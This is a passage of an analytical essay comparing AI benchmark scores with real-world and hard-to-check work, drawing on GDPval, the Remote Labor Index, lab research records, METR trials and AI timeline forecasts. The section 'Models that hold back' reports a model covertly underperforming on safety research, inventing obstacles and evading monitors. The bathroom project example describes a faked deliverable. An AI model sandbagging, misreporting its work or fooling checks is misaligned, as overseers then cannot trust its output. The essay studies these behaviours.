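| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (220 in the published results) | 240 freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, comparing unlabelled work | Three evaluators, taking the view of a reasonable client |
| Agreement among judges | 71% | 94.4% |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (the agent Manus) |
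| Later best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The later GDPval score comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compared the two tests when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still 4%. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce documents or spreadsheets. Most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index call for video, images, audio or 3D models, which current AI models handle less well. The projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. The first models tested on them had only an hour for each project, and much of the relevant software wasn't installed.

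People grade both tests, so none of these differences has to do with whether a computer can score the work. A program could easily have caught many of the early failures on the freelance projects. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including videos that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The low scores are evidence that models struggle with long, visual projects, but they don't show that a shortage of scores is the cause.

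The later rise from 2.5% to 15.8% means the best system went from completing 6 projects to about 38. Some of that gain came from a better setup. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized its work until it approved the result or the money ran out. But Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in a similar setup with a $50 budget, so the newer model probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

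The agreement figures in the table are also less comparable than they look, because judges agree easily when nearly all the work is bad. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time, because both would usually say no. When the evaluators chose the better of two AI deliverables or called a tie, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. However, they rarely picked opposite winners, and Mazeika and colleagues checked every deliverable the evaluators had marked as a success.

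GDPval has the opposite problem, because its judges must often choose between two good pieces of work. Suppose two experts each pick a winner, and each is right with probability q. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 71% when q is about 82%. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of the comparisons. The real limit may be higher, since GDPval allows ties and experts make fewer mistakes when one piece is much worse. But a model that scores 74% may already be close to the highest score these judges can reliably give.

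A high score also saves less time than one might expect, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model for a result, reviews it, and redoes the task if the model's work isn't better than a person's. If the model wins with probability w, the expected time is:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × person's time

On average, a person needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person and won 39% of the time, but an expert who used it this way would finish only 1.12 times as fast. If the model won less than about 27% of the time, using it would slow the expert down. Unless reviews became shorter, even a model that always won would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast. This supports Catalini and colleagues' prediction that the cost of checking will limit the value of cheap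 machine work.

### What judges miss

Expert judges see the finished work and the request that led to it, but much of the difficulty in real work is finding out what to do. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the GDPval requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Someone who asks for a five-year company strategy usually can't supply that context in advance.

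Appearance also affects the grades. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to check its documents for errors and bad formatting and gave it extra tools and attempts. Before that, over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Clients care about appearance, but some of the improvement may come from tidier documents rather than better judgement. Experts can also be wrong about which work is better. When other experts looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work as better in about 23% of their ratings.

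Evaluators of the freelance projects took 11 minutes on average to judge work that had taken people 29 hours. Eleven minutes is enough to spot a cut-off video, but serious faults can be harder to find. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model with no surface textures, along with a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the picture wasn't made from it.

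The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to make such checks, and tuned it to match people's average grade for four earlier systems. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But anyone who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how fast models were improving, and a model trained to score well with it might learn to produce more convincing fakes.

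Judges cannot see what happens after the work is delivered. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that people can evaluate only after a wait, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people.

### Olympiad questions and research tasks

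A similar contrast appears in science. FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, has one set of olympiad-style questions with short answers and another of open-ended tasks that resemble scientific research. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the first set and 25% on the second.

A model grades answers to the research tasks on a ten-point rubric, and an answer needs at least seven points to pass. A model taking the test that usually earned six would therefore score close to zero, and a small improvement could raise its score a lot. The research tasks may also be harder, so we can't tell from the 52-point difference how much lacking an exact answer to check lowers scores. METR's two studies are better evidence on this question because they grade the same code in two ways.

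### Forecasts and proteins

Events provide a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though it arrives late. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with AI bots on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is essentially:

score = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

Both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 61% and the bots 50%, the professionals lead by 20 points, which was about the average gap in spring 2025. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The professionals would get the same lead by giving the actual outcome 50.13% when the bots gave it 50%, and Metaculus counts this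 as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026.

In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that people could enter too, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the contest before.

This is some of the best evidence against a lasting gap. Forecasting requires weighing incomplete and conflicting information, and strategists have to forecast whenever they plan for a competitor's response. But forecasting is unusually easy to turn into training data. Developers can collect thousands of past questions, hide everything published after each one opened, and score the model's answer immediately. Someone has also already chosen each question and defined what counts as a yes. The summer questions covered only months.

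Laboratory tests also give delayed but objective scores. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that attach to chosen targets. About 11% of the designs attached, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). Specialized biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result doesn't reflect the general-purpose models' ability alone.

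A success rate of 11% is useful when a laboratory can reliably identify the successes. If each design has the same independent chance, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. But binding is only a proxy for a useful medicine, which has to be safe and effective in people. The 11% shows what general-purpose models can do now but not how fast they are improving, because there is no earlier result from such a model to compare it with.

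### A lasting gap or a delay

Models may be stuck at a lower level wherever people do the grading, or they may improve along the same curve as on automatic tests, only later. METR raised the second possibility in 2025 because agents were already making decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality. It added that a lot depends on whether model judges can replace automatic scores in training. The Center for AI Safety's judge performed poorly, which is a bad sign for that approach, although the rubric experiments in medicine and fiction had some success with imperfect judges.

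The two views can predict almost the same results for years. Suppose that a model's odds of passing automatic tests quadruple every year. In the optimist's version, the score under human review reaches each level a year later. In the sceptic's version, reviewers always reject half of what passes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Passes tests | Passes review, if only delayed | Passes review, if the gap lasts |
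|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 47% |

The gap between tests and review widens at first in both versions, so the widening that METR tentatively found doesn't favour either. The newest model in its study passed the tests on about two-thirds of the problems, which is roughly where the two versions begin to differ. Repeating the study with current models would be much more informative.

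For now, the newer scores fit a delay better than a plateau. Between 2025 and 2026, the best score rose by 26 percentage points on GDPval and from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, and it seems to have risen considerably on FrontierCode. None of these tests shows the best models levelling off far below professionals. Lewis's argument about scales implies that we can't say whether these gains are faster or slower than those in mathematics. We also can't work out a single delay for all human-judged work. Entropic Thoughts reports that maintainer review cuts a model's 50% time horizon from 50 minutes to 8, which would be a delay of about 11 months at METR's recent rate of growth. But time horizons don't apply to the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, because models do no worse on the projects that take people longer.

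Sceptics' best remaining argument is that these tests, like the automatic ones, cover work that developers can also train on. Researchers can build a test only where judges recognize good work when they see it or where events show fairly soon whether the work was good, and neither is true of a five-year strategy. Progress on these tests makes it less likely that models will fail at all work that lacks an automatic score, but it is only indirect evidence about work that even experts can't judge until years later.

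## What AI companies and users observe in real work

Test makers have to choose tasks that somebody can grade. But researchers at an AI company give its agents whatever work they need done, including vague requests and tasks whose results stay unclear for weeks. Records of that work could therefore show how models perform on tasks that tests leave out. These records are hard to interpret, though, because nobody assigns the tasks at random and the company usually grades its own product.

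### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its researchers use coding agents. For the first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether tasks requested by researchers had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by its own estimate of how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. Agents still needed a lot of steering, and over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

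The analysis covered only tasks for which OpenAI could find a "ground truth outcome" and excluded those where the classifier was uncertain. Suppose (with invented numbers) that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 have uncertain outcomes. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Research plans probably have uncertain outcomes more often than bug fixes do, so the September figures are least informative about work that is hard to check.

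The second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any human help:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Such a change could greatly alter the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If they learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would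 be 68%. The change could also have hidden some progress, because OpenAI noticed in September that researchers had started handing over longer and higher-level tasks.

Agents did not consistently do better at work that is easier to check, although Wei's verifier's law might suggest they would. They did better at answering technical questions (72%) than at building environments for training and testing models (29%), according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Yet a computer can test whether serving code works and how fast it runs, while no program can reliably tell whether a message to colleagues is clear and complete.

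Other factors may matter more than checkability. Watching a training run mostly takes patience, whereas serving code has to fit into a large, complicated system. The tasks may also have differed in length. The figures could also overstate success on the hard-to-check work. Bad serving code crashes or runs slowly, so somebody notices, while a subtle mistake in an analysis may pass as a success. TechRadar reports that work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need people to recheck a random sample of the successes in each category.

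Patel expects the shortage of training simulators to ease once AI can build them itself. At OpenAI, agents build such environments without help only 29% of the time, though an agent that needs some help may still save a lot of work.

High-level planning, such as choosing what to work on, made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced in September. OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea came from a person but only worked well after Codex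 suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

Researchers also complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop", and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. This evidence comes from a few people's recollections, and it is hard to divide the credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. But it suggests that models, which used to contribute almost nothing to choosing ideas, have started to contribute more, at least in one area.

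### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares 80% time horizons for real work, taken from the companies' internal data, with his estimates of what METR's horizon would be, based on a model's score on a capabilities index. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark estimate for the leading models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

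Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks, because a computer has to score them. He also says the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's November figures supports part of this. It fits METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges):

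| Implied horizon | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's and barely rises. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, not far short of the 3.1-fold growth implied by METR's recent doubling time of 131 days. At both success rates, AI performance on real work is well behind its performance on benchmarks. Whether it is also improving more slowly depends on which success rate is used. Each month's curve is fitted to only two data points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than the two-hour tasks that OpenAI reported.

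Naam answers three objections. One is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon in particular. The invented model from earlier has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of its tasks are impossible whatever their length, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then drops to 3 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only to about 2 hours 45 minutes. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of Naam's gap, as well as the slow growth at 80%. Benchmarks mostly avoid such tasks because their makers check that the tasks can be done. But part of a good employee's job is to recognise an impossible task early, so these failures are still relevant to general intelligence.

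The second objection is that the capabilities index may estimate time horizons poorly. That seems right for the longest horizons, since 26.7 hours is well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

The third is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable data, without which outsiders can't rule this out. But such a lead can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that figure comes from Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal results with benchmark estimates for the same models.

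The human times may differ too. OpenAI's estimates may describe its own researchers, who know their code well and might need only a fifth as long as METR's experts. In that case, the 33-fold gap shrinks to less than sevenfold. Naam is probably right that models do much worse on a company's everyday tasks than on benchmarks, but his ratios depend heavily on choices like these.

### Anthropic's evidence on judgement

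OpenAI's reports contain little about open-ended work. Anthropic tried to measure it in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which distinguishes three levels of work: carrying out a task someone else has specified, finding a way to reach a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one session, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude found that an obscure debugging setting was the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This would normally take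 a person two to three days.

Nobody told Claude how to find the fault, so this is good evidence that models can decide for themselves how to investigate a problem. But the goal was clear, and everyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. "Open-ended" here means that the method was left open, not that the result was hard to judge. Users don't correct mistakes they don't notice, so the judge may count some failures as successes.

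A second study tested judgement more directly. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

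Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so these rates don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, but this selection can't explain the improvement between models. With 129 cases, the 64% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The method is useful because it uses later events to score decisions that had no score when they were made. It works for research sessions that end within days, but a company would have to wait years to apply it to a five-year strategy.

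*When AI builds itself* also describes what Claude can do with a fixed goal. Before each release, Anthropic gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. METR's agents made far less progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, probably in part because people had already spent almost two years improving that program.

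In another project, agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They had to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

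Anthropic concludes that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could close them. But it says every capability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same curve. Ord disputes this, and Anthropic's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Claude graded most of the open-ended work and the comparison leaves out capabilities that nobody can measure.

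It also argues that good judgement may matter less than people think. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude can increasingly do that work. If researchers spent 5% of their time setting directions and AI took over the rest, each researcher could direct 20 times as much work, even if AI never learned to choose a direction. Research would then be much faster, given enough computing power for the extra experiments. Faster research would not by itself produce a system with general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, although researchers might find the missing methods sooner.

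By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people would need to do them, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

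Measures of output can overstate productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity, not quality. An agent that solves a problem in 500 lines where 50 would do looks ten times as productive by this measure, and leaves more code for someone to maintain.

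From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews to find out how much faster the research itself had become. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for this is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capabilities index.

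METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae. There was no comparison group of researchers working without AI. METR also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. Unreleased models also matter, because the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress, as thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

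The limit to well-specified tasks matters most for the title question. Anthropic's research involves many hard-to-check decisions, and AI seems to have helped the company as a whole move faster. But staff told METR that AI mostly worked as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, so people may have made the hard-to-check decisions while AI sped up the rest. And because the index measures the resulting models on easily verified tasks, we can't tell whether their judgement is also improving at twice the old rate.

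Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

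Both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes some steps 12 times as fast, and those steps used to take 55% of the time between an idea and a finished model. The other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, stays the same. The whole process then takes about half as long. But the polls don't show that this happened, since people could just as easily have overestimated their own speed.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed so much from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this problem, saying that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR is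 independent, so its conclusion is more credible than the company's own figures would be. It also didn't simply accept Anthropic's account. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Developers who felt faster

Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be wrong. Between February and June 2025, METR (2025) ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed real tasks from projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved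 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The participants in the trial had years of experience and were timed doing familiar work, yet they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. Judging whether AI has improved a decision is even harder when the results won't arrive for years. The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own productivity.

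METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part before (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). It considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had reduced their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so METR couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

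Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks in ten and 80% on the other three. If all the tasks are the same length, the average saving is 31%. But if developers keep those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. As the tools improve, people become more likely to hold such tasks back, which makes this kind of trial harder to run.

The earlier trial had a similar weakness. A developer who took part writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he submitted neatly defined tasks and left out large, open-ended ones, even though AI might have saved more time on those. So the trials, like most benchmarks and OpenAI's September analysis, leave out work that is hard to specify.

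Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate the value of AI's work, because people may use AI for tasks that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its May survey. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic also says that nobody would have done this kind of work without AI, so the fixes were worth something to the company but probably much less than four years of an engineer's time.

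People's choices are somewhat better evidence than their estimates. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. That choice was hypothetical, but some developers have actually turned down paid work because it forbade AI. The tools are probably useful to at least some of these people, but the developers in the first trial also chose to use tools that slowed them down.

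### Where checking limits the work

Agents have saved the most time where someone had already built a way to check the results. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language. With one engineer supervising, Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year, to read it all once.

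Bun's existing tests let the port go much faster than that. The new version was supposed to behave like the old one, so the same tests could check both. Claude could rely on years of work people had put into deciding what the program should do. The port is strong evidence that agents can manage very large projects of this kind. But most new products have no earlier version to compare with, and companies have no known correct strategy to check a new one against.

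Scientists have to check ideas against nature, which often takes much longer than running tests on code. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later ones such as testing become the bottleneck.

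Science can speed up even while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI helps it come up with 15 and test 12, it tests two more each month, but its backlog grows by three. The scientists then have to decide which hypotheses to leave untested, so their judgement matters more. If models could reliably pick out the most promising ones, the backlog would be less of a problem. The survey doesn't show whether they can, or whether the extra hypotheses are any good. Its time savings are also self-reported, like those of METR's developers.

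Scientists already use AI for some of these decisions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring possible directions, scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task required more expertise. This suggests that people keep spending time on the output where it is hardest to judge, as Catalini and colleagues' model would predict. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and the study does not measure whether the suggested directions turn out well.

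### Models that hold back

The comparisons so far assume that a model does its best. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes an exception. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the others, and it didn't tell users that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

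The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of these tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that in many such cases an open refusal would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors for bad behaviour mostly missed the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

This complicates the case for a stall, because a model that does poor work on a research plan may be capable of better work, even though people usually conclude that it lacks the ability. More training could then raise a model's ability while its results on some hard-to-check work stayed flat or got worse. There is no evidence yet that this is common outside the safety tasks OpenAI studied, and it can't explain low scores on ordinary tasks such as writing serving code.

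OpenAI could measure the gap because it had two versions of the same tasks and could grade both. Even then, detecting a difference between 10% and 16% takes about 490 graded items per version by the usual statistical standards. If a model held back when writing a company's strategy memo, the board would have no second version to compare it with.

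## Forecasts that depend on this question

Anyone predicting when AI will take over research has to estimate how far benchmark results are from real work. Some forecasters make that gap a parameter in a mathematical model, and others judge it by intuition.

### From time horizons to a date

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people within a few years. They have since built a model to estimate when AI might reach each milestone. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Their original method extended METR's trend in time horizons until it reached the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need.

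The forecasts account for hard-to-check work through the required horizon. METR's tasks are tidier than a company's, so the required horizon has to be long enough to make up for whatever the tests leave out. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

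The date of the milestone depends much more on whether the doublings are speeding up or slowing down than on the required horizon. If horizons double every four months, tripling the required horizon delays the milestone by only about six months. The 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work would add 20 months.

A rough calculation shows the difference. It starts from an 80% horizon of three hours, which models reached in April 2026 according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). It assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that a year of work is 2,000 hours.

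| Each doubling takes | Time to a one-year horizon | Time to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 25 months | 27 months |
| The same time | 38 months | 44 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 58 months | 74 months |

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa warns that changing this one parameter in the *AI 2027* team's model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. So a fixed gap between benchmarks and real work delays these forecasts by a year or two, and a delay of decades requires a ceiling or a gap that keeps growing.

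The team has also become wary of time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

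months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 now, that the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time is five months. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months after August 2026, in about May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32 adds less than four months. But if the present uplift is only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to spring 2030.

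Uplift covers an engineer's whole job, including the parts that no test measures, but most of the evidence for it is people's opinions of their own speed. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters argue that a constant tendency to exaggerate wouldn't create such a trend. That is reasonable, but the developers in METR's first trial couldn't tell whether AI made them faster or slower.

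### From coding to research

An Automated Coder may lack what the *AI 2027* team calls research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. The team covers this skill in a second part of the model. Its parameters include how quickly AI's taste improves and how valuable a top researcher's taste is compared with a median researcher's (about four times as valuable, in all three authors' estimates).

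Lifland raised his estimate of the first parameter because of a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste on P-Zero's "verifiable tasks". This is encouraging evidence about a skill many people thought models lacked, but it leaves his estimate for hard-to-check judgement resting partly on checkable tasks.

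The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland expects a shortage of good training data to slow progress a little, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Brendan Halstead suspects that models' reasoning habits and alignment may improve more slowly than their technical skill. For this and other reasons, he lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. These adjustments are small compared with the effect of the model's own assumptions. Lifland's median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, partly because the team corrected its model, and then moved about a year and a half earlier in early 2026.

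Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to see what drives the answer. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute, E, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/E₅₀)^(−v))

In Kwa's model, v measures how readily better AI models turn into more automation. It is low if research includes a long tail of tasks that are hard to train for. Going from automating 50% of research tasks to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the highest v Kwa allows, and about 240 million times as much at the lowest. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year in the model. If that rate continued, the transition would take 2.7 years at the highest v and 7.5 years at the lowest. The full model also includes the speedup from AI's own work and a later slowdown in computing growth, and its median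 date for 99% automation is 2032.

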